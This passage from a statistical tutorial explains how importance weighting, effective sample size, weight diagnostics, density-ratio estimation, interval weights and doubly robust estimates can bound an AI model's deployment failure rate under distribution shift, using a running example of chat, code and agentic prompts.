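where 1_A is 1 for members of A and 0 for everything else. The left side is an average over all deployment inputs, so the ordinary weights apply to it. To test a false-positive rate of 5%, the tester scores a flagged legitimate transaction as 1, a legitimate transaction that passes as 0, and every fraudulent one as 0.05. Each score is then multiplied by w. The scores stay between 0 and B, and any test from this section that accepts values in that range will work, including the betting test. Clopper–Pearson will not, because the scores are no longer only 0 or 1.

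The method loses power when the group is small. If A makes up a share a of deployment inputs and has a true failure rate of R_A, the average on the left differs from r by a(R_A − r). For a group that makes up 1% of deployment, a gap of two percentage points between R_A and r shrinks to 0.02 percentage points, and the test has to detect that difference among weighted scores that range from 0 to B.

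## What theory proves about uneven weights

A weighted test set contains less information than its size suggests, because a few inputs with large weights can dominate the estimate. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of direct draws from deployment that would give about the same precision. The standard formula gives about 3,560 for the 10,000 prompts in the running example, but the real figure for this model is about 1,400, because its failures are concentrated among the agentic prompts, which have weight 10.

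### Deriving the effective sample size

The simplest derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers. Suppose n outcomes are independent and all have variance σ². Their weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², while a plain average of m such outcomes has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ².

This is the sample version of the formula. Since the average weight is 1, it approaches n/E_P[w²] in a large sample. In the example it is 10,000²/28,125, or about 3,556.

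Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that this derivation is unrealistic for importance sampling, where the weight and the outcome both depend on the input. The derivation in general use compares the variance of the self-normalised estimate with that of a direct sample. For a failure indicator it runs as follows:

1. With n inputs drawn directly from deployment, the variance of the failure rate is R_Q(1 − R_Q)/n.
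2. The variance of the self-normalised estimate is about (1/n) E_P[w²(L − R_Q)²]. One factor of w turns an average over P into an average over Q, so this equals (1/n) E_Q[w(L − R_Q)²].
3. If w and (L − R_Q)² are uncorrelated in deployment, the average of their product is the product of their averages, E_Q[w] × R_Q(1 − R_Q). By the same change of distribution, E_Q[w] = E_P[w²].
4. The weighted variance is then E_P[w²] times the direct one, so n weighted inputs are worth n/E_P[w²] direct ones.

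When failures are rare, (L − R_Q)² is close to 1 for a failure and close to 0 for a success, so the third step assumes that failures have the same average weight as other deployment inputs. In the example, the average weight is 2.81 for a deployment input and 7.14 for a deployment failure. Dividing 10,000 by 7.14 gives the real figure of 1,400. With the same weights and the same deployment failure rate of 0.6%, the figure would be about 1,000 if every failure were agentic and about 16,000 if every failure were in chat.

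Elvira and colleagues list several other approximations in the derivation. It ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimate and replaces the variance of a ratio with a linear approximation. It assumes the weights average exactly 1, although people use the formula for weights known only up to a constant. It also assumes every input comes independently from a single distribution, whereas a typical test suite combines several sources.

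The result always lies between 1 and n, so it can't reach the 16,000 of the chat case or fall to zero when the true variance is infinite. It doesn't depend on the inputs themselves, so 10,000 copies of one prompt with equal weights would count as 10,000. It also doesn't depend on how rare failures are. If P and Q are identical and the model fails once in a million prompts, the formula gives 10,000 for a 10,000-prompt test that will probably contain no failures.

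Even a low value from the formula does not always mean a bad estimate. When Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a normal distribution from a sample with the wrong mean, the formula's value was always too high, but it was sometimes too low when the sample had the wrong variance instead.

*Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (Martino, Elvira and Louzada, 2016) shows that the formula measures how far the weights are from equal, and derives alternatives from other distance measures, including one based on entropy. In the example, the entropy version gives about 6,850, which is further from the true value than the original formula's result. No formula that uses only the weights can fix this. The formula's one guaranteed use is to bound the variance of the plain weighted estimate, which Metelli and colleagues prove is at most E_P[w²]/n wherever the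 failures are. In the example, this limits the standard error to 1.7 percentage points, eight times its actual value.

A more useful number for a tester is the same formula with wL in place of w, which Elvira and colleagues propose as an extension:

(Σ wᵢLᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²Lᵢ = 60²/428 = 8.4.

The 21 failures give about as much precision as 8.4 failures of equal weight, so the relative standard error is about 1/√8.4, or 34%. The four agentic failures contribute 93% of E_P[w²L], so they account for nearly all of the uncertainty.

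### Many small shifts

Small shifts in many features can make weights extremely uneven. Suppose a developer describes each input by 100 independent numerical features, each with a standard normal distribution in the test. In deployment, the mean of every feature is 0.3 standard deviations higher. For a single feature, E_P[w²] is exp(0.3²) = 1.09, and the effective sample size is 91% of n. Weights multiply across independent features, so for all 100, E_P[w²] is exp(9), or about 8,100. The 10,000 test inputs then have an effective sample size of 1.2. The calculation uses a formula for normal distributions from *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020).

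The distribution of the weights explains the collapse. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide to reusing samples from gravitational-wave analyses, notes that for a shifted normal distribution the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation equal to the shift. The combined shift here is 0.3 × √100 = 3, so ln w has a standard deviation of 3, around a mean of −4.5 in the test and +4.5 in deployment. The median test input has a weight of 0.011. Only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 test inputs have weights above 90, and they have to represent the half of deployment inputs with weights that high.

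Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, cautions against attributing uneven weights to the number of dimensions. Distributions tend to be further apart when there are more features, but they need not be. If only one of the 100 features had shifted, E_P[w²] would still be 1.09. This is one reason to leave out features that don't affect failure.

### Weights with an infinite second moment

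E_P[w²] is infinite when the test and deployment distributions are both normal and the deployment variance is at least twice the test variance. If P is a standard normal distribution and Q is normal with mean 0 and variance v, then w(x)² p(x) is proportional to exp(x²(1/2 − 1/v)), which shrinks for large x only if v is below 2. With one feature, E_P[w²] stays small even when v is close to 2. It is 1.15 at v = 1.5 and 2.3 at v = 1.9. With 100 independent features of this kind, it is 1.8 million at v = 1.5.

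An infinite second moment does not show up directly in a sample. At v = 2, the standard formula gives an effective sample size of about 6,400 for a typical sample of 10,000, although the theoretical value is zero. The formula gives a higher value because the sample doesn't contain the very large weights that are possible.

An estimate can still be useful when the second moment is infinite. If the model never fails on the extreme inputs, E_P[w²L] can be small. Even when the variance is infinite, most samples may still give an accurate answer. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes such a case, in which the mean squared error is infinite but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is finite. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average of ln w over deployment inputs, and the logarithm reduces the influence of rare, enormous weights. At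 v = 2, the KL divergence is only 0.15.

### The Chatterjee–Diaconis theorems

*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that the KL divergence, D = E_Q[ln w], determines how large a sample must be. If ln w stays close to D for most deployment inputs, a sample size of roughly exp(D) is necessary and sufficient, where exp(D) is the geometric mean weight of a deployment input.

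An input with weight exp(D) is exp(D) times rarer in the test than in deployment. If most deployment inputs have about that weight, a test set much smaller than exp(D) will contain almost none of them. To make this precise, let the test set have n = exp(D − t) inputs for some t > 0, and let a = exp(D − t/2) be a cutoff on the weights.

1. Weights average 1 in the test, so by Markov's inequality a test input has a weight above a with probability at most 1/a. The chance that any of the n inputs does is at most n/a = e^(−t/2).
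2. If none does, the average weight in the sample comes entirely from weights of a or less. The expected contribution of such weights is the share of deployment inputs whose weight is at most a.
3. By Markov's inequality again, the chance that this contribution reaches 1 − ε is at most that share divided by 1 − ε.

Adding the two probabilities gives

P(average weight ≥ 1 − ε) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P_Q(ln w ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − ε).

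When ln w is concentrated around D and t is large enough, both terms are small, so the average weight, which should be 1, will almost certainly be too low. For a model that fails on every input, the plain weighted estimate of the failure rate equals the average weight, so it too will be too low.

In the other direction, with n = exp(D + t), the mean absolute error of the plain estimate is at most

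√R_Q × (e^(−t/4) + 2√P_Q(ln w > D + t/2)).

The e^(−t/4) term bounds the sampling noise from inputs with weights up to exp(D + t/2). The remaining term bounds the error from inputs with larger weights, which the sample may miss.

For the 100 shifted features, D is 4.5 and exp(D) is only 90, compared with a second moment of 8,100. But 90 inputs would not be enough, because the standard deviation of ln w is 3, which is large relative to D and makes exp(D) only a rough threshold. One standard deviation above D corresponds to about 1,800 inputs, and two to about 36,000.

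An absolute error of one percentage point is no help to someone estimating a rate of 0.6%. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore measure the error relative to the true probability, and they replace Q with Q conditioned on the event. When the event is a failure, exp(D) becomes

(geometric mean weight of deployment failures)/R_Q.

In the running example this is 5.07/0.006, or about 845 prompts, compared with 1/0.006, or about 167, for direct draws from deployment. The estimate starts to work at roughly this number, but good precision takes many more prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the theorem limits the mean error to 54% of the true rate, while the actual standard error is 34%. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

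Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for the estimate to converge to the true rate as failures become rarer and samples larger. The weight of a typical deployment failure must become negligible compared with nR_Q, the expected total weight of the observed failures. In the example, nR_Q is 60, and the weight of one agentic failure is 17% of that. They also prove that a large expected number of observed failures is necessary but not sufficient, because a test can produce many low-weight failures and still miss the ones that matter most in deployment.

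### Why the estimate is usually too low

Suppose the deployment in the running example includes one more type of prompt, which makes up one in a million test prompts but 0.5% of deployment. Its weight is 5,000, and the model always fails on it. With 99% probability, the 10,000 test prompts contain none of this type. The estimate then stays at about 0.6%, while the true failure rate is about 1.1%, above the normal approximation's upper bound of 0.94%. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single such prompt adds 50 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the frequent underestimates on average over many tests, but a developer normally runs only one.

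Underestimating the failure rate is the dangerous error for a safety claim, and nothing in the results looks wrong. The inequalities for known weights hold only if the tester accounts for the rare prompt when calculating their inputs. Including it raises the maximum weight from 10 to 5,000 and E_P[w²L] from 0.04 to 25. Maurer's inequality would then add a margin of 12 percentage points.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, studied estimates of the probability of rare events in sums of many independent variables, when the sample grows exponentially but too slowly for an accurate estimate. The estimate is then either zero or close to the probability of a smaller event, made up of the outcomes in the true event that a sample of that size can reach. It rises toward the correct value as the sample grows. An estimated failure rate that keeps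 climbing as the test set gets bigger is therefore a sign that the test set is still too small, even if each estimate looks precise.

The self-normalised estimate can be wrong in either direction. It divides by the sum of the weights in the sample, so when the sample is too small it approximates the failure rate on only the part of deployment the test has covered. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case in which the outcome is 1 (a failure) on every low-weight input and 0 on the rest. A small sample will probably contain only low-weight inputs, which makes the estimate 100% however low the true rate is. If the model instead fails only on the high-weight inputs, the same sample gives an estimate of zero. This case seems more likely in practice, since the inputs that are rare in a test are often ones the developer hasn't thought much about.

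### Diagnostics

Testers usually check a weighted estimate by computing its empirical variance from the same sample. The variance can look acceptably small even when the estimate is too low, because the sample is missing the inputs that would have increased both. Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate this problem with a binomial distribution. In testing terms, each input could have 100 independent yes-or-no features, each "yes" half the time in the test and 70% of the time in deployment. The model fails on every input, so the correct estimate is 100%.

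Test inputs have about 50 "yes" features and deployment inputs about 70. An input with 50 has a weight of 0.00016, and one with 70 has a weight of about 3,700. More likely than not, none of 100 test inputs has more than 62. When that happens, the estimated failure rate averages about 5%, with an estimated standard error of about three percentage points. Chatterjee and Diaconis found that the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small as they increased the sample size to a million, and that it was a misleading measure of the actual error.

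They also prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every P and Q, at which the empirical variance will probably fall below that tolerance. Low empirical variance is therefore not a valid test of accuracy, because some choices of P and Q need a larger sample than that for an accurate estimate. Their bound on the sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem shows a flaw in principle, and the binomial example is better evidence of how the test performs in practice.

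Estimating E_P[w²] or the KL divergence from the sample has a similar weakness, and a table in Sanz-Alonso's paper seems to contain an example. For a normal distribution shifted by 3.5 standard deviations, Sanz-Alonso estimated the second moment from a simulation with 100 million draws and derived a necessary sample size of about 10,000. The exact formula in Sanz-Alonso and Wang gives about 173,000 with the same settings. The likely reason for the difference is that the second moment comes mostly from values around seven standard deviations out, which even 100 million draws will almost never include.

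Chatterjee and Diaconis propose instead measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. If this share is below some threshold, such as 1%, the sample is probably large enough. They prove that the share is small whenever the estimate has converged, but they can prove only in special cases that a small share implies convergence. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), a study of financial risk, records both this share and the effective sample size.

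In their own counterexample, the test distribution is uniform over N inputs, while deployment puts slightly more than half of its probability on one input and spreads the rest evenly over the others. That input has a weight of (N + 1)/2, and every other input has a weight of 1/2. If N is a million, a test of 10,000 inputs will miss the heavily weighted one 99% of the time. All the observed weights are then equal, so both diagnostics look perfect even though the test missed an input that makes up about half of deployment. Something like this could happen if a customer's automated system sent the same prompt over and over.

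The tester can detect this problem from the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1. This check works only if the tester knows the weights exactly, not just up to a constant, and has not rescaled them to average 1.

The table gives typical values of the three diagnostics for 10,000 test inputs.

| Case | Effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² | Largest weight's share | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
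| Running example | 3,560 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 100 features, each shifted by 0.3 | about 40 | about 12% | about 0.85 |
| One input makes up half of deployment | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| Extra prompt type with weight 5,000 | 3,560 | 0.1% | 0.995 |

All three diagnostics miss the extra prompt type, which causes almost half of all deployment failures. Its absence from the test lowers the average weight by only 0.005, less than half the random variation in that average. The diagnostics measure how well the test covers deployment as a whole, but when the failure rate is around 1%, the uncovered 0.5% of deployment can account for a large share of the failures.

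*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) instead fits a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest weights and estimates its shape parameter k. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5. If the largest weights are smoothed as the paper proposes, the estimate remains usable up to a k of about 0.7. For the wider normal distribution above, k is 1 − 1/v, so it reaches 0.5 when the deployment variance is twice the test variance and 0.7 when it is 3.3 times. The paper also recommends computing k for the weight times the outcome, which is the right quantity for failure rates, but 21 failures provide very few tail values to fit.

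The diagnostics that use only weights don't need graded outputs. So if a tester can easily draw more inputs from P, it makes sense to compute the weights for a million inputs before deciding which 10,000 to grade. In the example with the extra prompt type, a million draws would have a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt.

### Choosing the test inputs

The best way to fix uneven weights is to choose a better test distribution. In the running example, testing the three prompt types in their deployment proportions would cut the standard error from 0.207 to 0.077 percentage points with the same number of graded outputs.

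Testing the risky types more can make the estimate slightly more precise. The variance of the plain estimate depends on E_P[w²L], which is smallest when each type's share of the test is proportional to its share of deployment times the square root of its failure rate. With the failure rates in the example, the best shares are 24.2% chat, 32.5% code and 43.3% agentic. The standard error then falls to 0.065 points, equivalent to about 14,000 direct draws. The standard formula for the effective sample size gives only 7,100 for this design, so a tester who relied on it would reject the better test.

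This gain is small, and it depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Beh and colleagues study a simple case, the probability that a high-dimensional normal variable is extreme in one particular direction. If the sampling distribution is the normal distribution closest to the event in KL divergence, the required sample size no longer grows as the event becomes rarer. But if the tester's estimate of the direction doesn't converge to the true one, the divergence grows without limit. The researchers also suspect that direct sampling, when there is enough data for it to work, may converge faster than the optimised version because the optimised weights have such heavy tails. Red-teaming carries a similar risk. A suite that concentrates on one known failure will measure it well, but the inputs that cause an unknown failure become rarer in the test and so get larger weights.

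Researchers disagree somewhat about what to minimise when choosing a test distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest minimising the KL divergence, because the variance is a poor measure of accuracy when the weights have long tails. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) supports that choice but notes that a conservative user might prefer to minimise the variance. For a guaranteed upper bound on a failure rate, the maximum weight B matters more than either, because the bound after n test cases with no failures is about 3B/n.

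A simple way to keep the maximum weight low is to include prompts from the deployment mix in the test. If they make up a share α of the test and the rest come from anywhere else, p(x) is at least αq(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. If the developer keeps half of the original test and replaces the other half with prompts in deployment proportions, the maximum weight falls from 10 to 1.8 and the standard error from 0.207 to 0.097 points. After a test with no failures, the bound would be 0.055% instead of 0.30%. The extra prompt type would also be much harder to miss, since about 25 of the 5,000 new prompts would belong to it.

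The weights in such a test should use the probability of each input under the whole mixture, not under the source it came from. Elvira and colleagues report that this always performs at least as well. It also avoids giving a prompt from the red-teaming half an enormous weight just because red-teamers rarely write prompts like it. But the developer needs a source of realistic deployment inputs before release, such as the recent conversations with an earlier model that Williams and colleagues used.

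## What theory proves about weights estimated from unlabeled deployment data

A tester rarely knows the weights but can often estimate them without grading anything, using the n test inputs and an unlabeled deployment sample of m inputs drawn from Q. The estimated weight ŵ(x) can be accurate when a few features describe the inputs well. The guarantee is harder to keep, because the bounds for known weights do not account for errors in ŵ. In the running example, a method that accounts for these errors gives an upper bound of about 2.5% with m = 500, compared with 1.2% for known weights.

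### Ways to estimate the weights

The simplest method sorts both samples into bins and compares the counts. If a bin holds 20% of the deployment inputs and 2% of the test inputs, each test input in it gets a weight of 10. This method assumes that the true weight is roughly constant within each bin. It works when the bins are three prompt types, but not when they are built from many features. Dividing each of ten features into three ranges produces 59,049 bins, far more than 10,000 test inputs can fill.

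A classifier can handle more features. The tester trains it to tell the two samples apart and then converts its output into a weight:

1. Pool the n test inputs with the m deployment inputs, and label each one with its source.
2. Train the classifier to output g(x), the probability that a pooled input x came from the test.
3. The ideal g(x) is n p(x)/(n p(x) + m q(x)). Solving for q(x)/p(x) gives

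ŵ(x) = (n/m) (1/g(x) − 1).

In the example, the pool contains 200 agentic prompts from the test and about 100 from deployment, so g is 2/3 and the weight is 20 × 0.5 = 10. The classifier has to output accurate probabilities, not just rank the inputs correctly, because a small change in g can greatly change the weight. With samples of equal size, lowering g from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the weight from 49 to 99. An overfitted classifier that has memorised the source of every input gives all the test inputs a weight of zero, so the tester should train it on separate data.

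Kernel mean matching skips the classifier and looks for weights that make the test sample resemble the deployment sample. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With xᵢ for test inputs and x′ⱼ for deployment inputs, the weights minimise

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σₗ wᵢ wₗ k(xᵢ, xₗ) − (2/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ).

Up to a constant, this is the squared distance between the weighted test sample and the deployment sample. If the chance of failure is a smooth function of the input, as the kernel defines smoothness, the error in its weighted average is at most that distance times a measure of the function's roughness. The method therefore assumes that similar inputs have similar chances of failure. It gives weights only for the test inputs, so it can't give the maximum weight over all inputs.

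Almeida and colleagues used this method with a limit of 10,000 on each weight. They also required the average weight to be within 1 − 1/√n of 1. For 10,000 test inputs, this requirement only loosely constrains the average, allowing any value between 0.01 and 1.99.

Direct fitting chooses a function f to be as close as possible to the true weight. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, derive the least-squares version by expanding the mean squared error:

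E_P[(w − f)²] = E_P[w²] − 2E_P[wf] + E_P[f²].

The first term, E_P[w²], doesn't depend on f, and E_P[wf] equals E_Q[f]. The tester can therefore minimise E_P[f²] − 2E_Q[f], which requires only averages over the two samples. The tester can also use this score on held-out inputs to rank weight estimates, because the difference between two scores estimates the difference between the estimates' mean squared errors. The size of either error remains unknown because E_P[w²] is unknown.

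The KL version instead maximises the average of ln f over deployment inputs, with f constrained to average 1 over test inputs. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) note that the theory for kernel mean matching and for both kinds of direct fitting usually assumes that the weights have a maximum. Classifiers can represent weights without a maximum, but the theory for them typically assumes that the weights follow a particular formula.

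Given only the three prompt types, all these methods can produce the same weights as counting. They differ when nearly every input is unique, because the weights then depend on what each method assumes about similar inputs.

### How errors in the weights affect the estimate

For weights fitted on separate data, the expected value of the plain estimate is E_P[ŵL]. Subtracting R_Q = E_P[wL] gives the bias:

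|E_P[ŵL] − R_Q| = |E_P[(ŵ − w)L]| ≤ E_P[|ŵ − w| L].

Only errors in the weights of failing inputs affect the estimate, since L is zero for all other inputs. If the tester in the example estimates the agentic weight as 7 instead of 10, the four agentic failures contribute 28 instead of 40 to the weighted sum, and the estimate falls from 0.6% to 0.48%. Doubling the chat weight is a much larger relative error, but it raises the estimate by only 0.05 percentage points.

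For the self-normalised estimate, the large-sample bias is E_P[(ŵ − w)(L − R_Q)]/E_P[ŵ]. Weight errors on passing inputs now contribute a little to the bias, scaled by R_Q.

Weights that are accurate overall can still give a poor estimate of a rare failure rate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias of the plain estimate is at most the root-mean-square error of the weights times √R_P. With R_P at 0.21%, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 allows a bias of up to 0.46 points, nearly as large as the deployment failure rate. To guarantee a bias below 0.1 points this way, the tester would need a root-mean-square error of about 0.02 for weights that range from 0.6 to 10.

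The tester can check ŵ on any group recognisable from the inputs. The weights of the group's test inputs, divided by n, should add up to about the group's share of deployment. But the group that matters is the inputs on which the model fails, and finding its share of deployment would require graded outputs. A few test failures don't help much, because they show where the model fails but not how common such inputs are in deployment.

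An upper bound computed with estimated weights loses its guarantee because it bounds E_P[ŵL], which may be lower than the true deployment failure rate R_Q. Suppose the tester estimates the deployment shares from 500 inputs. As the tester grades more test outputs, the bound converges to the failure rate for the estimated mix, which is too low for about half of all possible deployment samples. A bound with a stated confidence of 95% would then be wrong almost half the time.

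With 10,000 test prompts, the added error is much smaller. Random variation in a deployment sample of 500 adds a standard error of 0.03 points, compared with about 0.2 points from the small number of failures. But the three prompt types are an easy case. A classifier with thousands of features can have much larger errors, which don't necessarily average out.

### How quickly the errors shrink when weights have no maximum

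Theorists have recently extended the error rates for estimated weights to cases without a maximum weight. Xu and colleagues fit neural networks by least squares and by a logistic objective similar to a classifier's. They prove that the mean squared error falls roughly as

n^(−2β/(d + 2β)),

where n is the size of each unlabeled sample, d is the number of features and β measures how smoothly the weight varies. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this rate without further assumptions.

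The rate is slow when there are many features. With β = 2, halving the mean squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data for two features and about 67 million times as much for 100 features.

Xu and colleagues require the weights to have sub-exponential tails, so very large weights must be exponentially rare in the test distribution. The logistic version also requires this of 1/w, so weights very close to zero must be rare too. An exponential test distribution and a gamma deployment distribution with w(x) = x satisfy the tail condition for least squares. Two normal distributions with different means and the same variance, one of the simplest examples of covariate shift, violate it.

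Liu and colleagues take a different route. They first estimate the relative density ratio

φ(x) = q(x)/((1 − α)p(x) + αq(x)),

which compares deployment with a mixture of the two populations and can never exceed 1/α. They then truncate the estimate and convert it back with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). The truncation caps the estimated weight at a limit that rises with the sample size, which amounts to clipping. If the weights below the limit were exact, clipping would lower the estimated failure rate by at most the share of deployment inputs whose weights exceed it.

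Converting φ to a weight magnifies any error in φ. With α = 0.5, an error of 0.01 in φ changes a weight of 10 by only about 0.6, but it changes a weight of 100 to about 66 or 203, depending on the direction of the error. Large weights are therefore still hard to estimate, but the difficulty now arises in the conversion.

Their error bound holds with high probability, whereas Xu and colleagues bound the error only on average. The bound requires the weights to have more than two finite moments, but it shrinks as the sample grows only if they have more than four. For two normal distributions with the same mean, this would require the deployment variance to be less than 1.33 times the test variance. If the normals differ only in mean, all moments of the weights are finite, although the theorem formally covers only inputs from a compact space.

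A tester can't get a number to add to a failure-rate bound from either result, because both contain constants that depend on the unknown weight function. The results are better evidence about how much data a problem needs. For fitting a regression model, Liu and colleagues find that the size of the unlabeled samples may have to grow as fast as the square of the size of the labeled sample. That would mean having far more unlabeled data than labeled data, the reverse of having 10,000 graded prompts and 500 ungraded ones.

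### Interval weights

Park and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each weight a range instead of a single value:

1. Sort the inputs into K bins. When there are many features, the bins group inputs with similar weights according to a classifier.
2. In each bin, compute Clopper–Pearson lower and upper limits for the test share and for the deployment share.
3. Divide the lower deployment limit by the upper test limit to get the lowest plausible weight, and the upper deployment limit by the lower test limit to get the highest.
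4. Give each failing test input the upper weight for its bin and each passing input the lower weight.
5. Set B to the largest upper weight, apply rejection sampling, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from the inputs that remain.

The fourth step finds the worst case without any search. Another failure among the remaining inputs can only raise the bound, and another pass can only lower it, so the bound is highest when each failure gets the highest weight in its range and each pass gets the lowest.

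The tester also has to split the permitted error probability δ into δ_w for the weights and δ_C for the failures. The final bound can be too low only if a weight range misses the true weight or the failure count is unusually low. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most δ_w + δ_C, even if the two events are related, so the tester can use the same test inputs for both calculations.

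Suppose the 500 deployment inputs in the example are 250 chat, 150 code and 100 agentic prompts. With δ = 0.05, the tester assigns 0.025 to the failures and divides the other 0.025 equally among the twelve limits on shares.

| Prompt type | Limits on deployment share | Limits on test share | Estimated weight | Weight for passes | Weight for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 43.5–56.5% | 78.8–81.1% | 0.625 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
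| Code | 24.3–36.2% | 16.9–19.1% | 1.667 | 1.27 | 2.14 |
| Agentic | 15.1–25.6% | 1.6–2.4% | 10 | 6.2 | 15.8 |

The maximum weight is now 15.8, and rejection sampling keeps about 500 prompts, including five or six failures. The bound is 2.3% for five failures and 2.6% for six, about twice the typical 1.2% with known weights. Other bounds can use the same weight ranges. The self-bounding inequality needs only their upper ends, because wL is zero on passes, and it gives 2.6% without a random draw.

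Much of the increase comes from assuming the worst case in every bin at once. These worst cases can't all occur together, because the upper limits on the three deployment shares add up to 118%. Park and colleagues considered requiring the weights to average 1, but found the resulting maximisation hard to solve exactly.

Even an unlimited number of deployment inputs would lower the upper bound on the agentic weight only to 12.3, because the test contains 200 agentic prompts and their true share of the test distribution is uncertain. Sorting more ungraded test prompts by type would reduce that uncertainty. A developer who chose the test shares when designing the test would already know them.

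### The objection about tuning

The example assumes every prompt of one type has the same weight. When weights vary within a bin, Park and colleagues add a smoothness constant E to the upper limit on each share and subtract it from the lower limit. E must therefore be at least as large as the error from treating the densities as constant within the bin.

Almeida and colleagues object that there are no guidelines for choosing E or the number of bins. They add that the method assumes smoothly varying densities, which may not suit data that mix categories with numbers, such as bank transactions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that no systematic rule exists. With 2,048 features, they could not calculate E, so they set it to 0.001 and used ten bins, each large enough to keep the Clopper–Pearson limits narrow.

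The choice can matter a great deal for rare types of input. In the example, an E of 0.001 raises the upper limit on the agentic weight from 15.8 to 16.9. An E of 0.01 raises it to 43 and the bound to about 6%. If E exceeds 0.0162, the lower limit on the agentic test share reaches zero and the weight has no upper limit.

The objection is right that the guarantee depends on an assumption the tester cannot check. Almeida and colleagues instead used kernel mean matching and took the weights as accurate. That approach also depends on such an assumption, and it leaves no margin for sampling error. Interval weights at least account for the part of the error that comes from limited data.

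### Weighting on fewer features

Leaving out features makes the weights easier to estimate and usually more even. Let h(x) be a shorter description of the input, such as its type, a few chosen features or a representation learned by a neural network. The weight on this description is

v(h) = Q(h)/P(h) = E_P[w | h],

the average of the original weights over test inputs with the same description. The bias from using v instead of w is

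E_P[vL] − R_Q = −E_P[Cov_P(w, L | h)].

The estimate is therefore correct exactly when the covariance between the weight w and failure within groups of inputs that share a description h averages to zero over the groups. This holds if h contains everything about the input that affects failure. It also holds if h contains everything that has changed in frequency, because w is then constant within each group.

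Weighting by prompt type meets neither condition in the earlier case where agentic tasks are longer and harder in deployment. Suppose half of the agentic test prompts are short tasks that fail 1% of the time, half are long tasks that fail 3% of the time, and all agentic tasks in deployment are long. The correct weights are then 20 for the long tasks and zero for the short ones, but weighting by type gives both a weight of 10. More test or deployment data would not remove the resulting error.

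Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, analyse weights on a learned representation h. Their error bound includes a mismatch term for relevant information that h leaves out. This term is the average, over deployment, of the difference between the test and deployment populations' outcome probabilities given h. It is zero if h keeps all the relevant information. When the outcome is failure, the term is also an upper limit on the bias above.

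A representation h may contain enough information to predict the correct answer but not enough to predict failure. For example, brightness doesn't change which animal is in a photograph, but the model may fail more often on dark photographs. If h omits brightness and deployment has more night scenes than the test set, the weighted estimate of the failure rate will be too low. Almeida and colleagues used the model's own class scores as h. This is valid if the scores are the true class probabilities, but an overconfident model can give the same scores to inputs with very different chances of failure.

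When the condition holds, the gain can be large. Jiao and colleagues prove that using v instead of w reduces the variance of a weighted loss. For a failure indicator L, the reduction is E_P[L Var_P(w | h)]. In the earlier example with 100 shifted features, E_P[w²] was about 8,100 and the effective sample size was 1.2. If only two of those features affect failure, weighting on just those two lowers the second moment to 1.2 and raises the effective sample size to about 8,350. The error rate for estimated weights also then depends on the dimension of the representation instead of the dimension of the full input.

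Jiao and colleagues also analyze a case that closely resembles failure-rate estimation, in which the fitted predictor is a single constant. The test inputs are uniform, and the deployment density of each feature slopes up or down by an amount τ. Each irrelevant feature multiplies the main error term of ordinary weighting by 1 + τ²/3, so fifty such features with τ = 0.5 would multiply it by about 55. Weighting on only the one relevant feature avoids this increase.

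In that case, an algorithm can identify the relevant feature from a fairly small labeled sample, because both outcomes are common. Identifying the relevant features from 21 failures would be much harder. Wilkins-Reeves, Chen and colleagues advise particular care in choosing a weight estimator for high-dimensional embeddings, the long numerical descriptions that large pre-trained models produce (*Multiply Robust Estimation for Local Distribution Shifts with Multiple Domains*, 2024).

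### The doubly robust estimate

A tester can also protect against weight errors by modeling the failures directly. Let r(x) be the true chance of failure on input x, the same in both populations under covariate shift, and let r̂(x) be a model's prediction of it. The doubly robust estimate is

(1/m) Σⱼ r̂(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)(Lᵢ − r̂(xᵢ)).

The first term is the average predicted failure rate on the deployment sample. The second uses the graded test results to correct the prediction. If the tester fits ŵ and r̂ on separate data, the bias follows in three steps:

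1. The expected value of the estimate is E_Q[r̂] + E_P[ŵ(r − r̂)].
2. Subtracting R_Q = E_Q[r] leaves E_Q[r̂ − r] + E_P[ŵ(r − r̂)].
3. By the reweighting identity, E_Q[r̂ − r] = E_P[w(r̂ − r)], so the bias is

E_P[(ŵ − w)(r − r̂)].

The bias is the expected product of the errors in the weights and the predictions, so it is zero if either the weights or the predictions are correct. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its magnitude is at most the product of the two root-mean-square errors.

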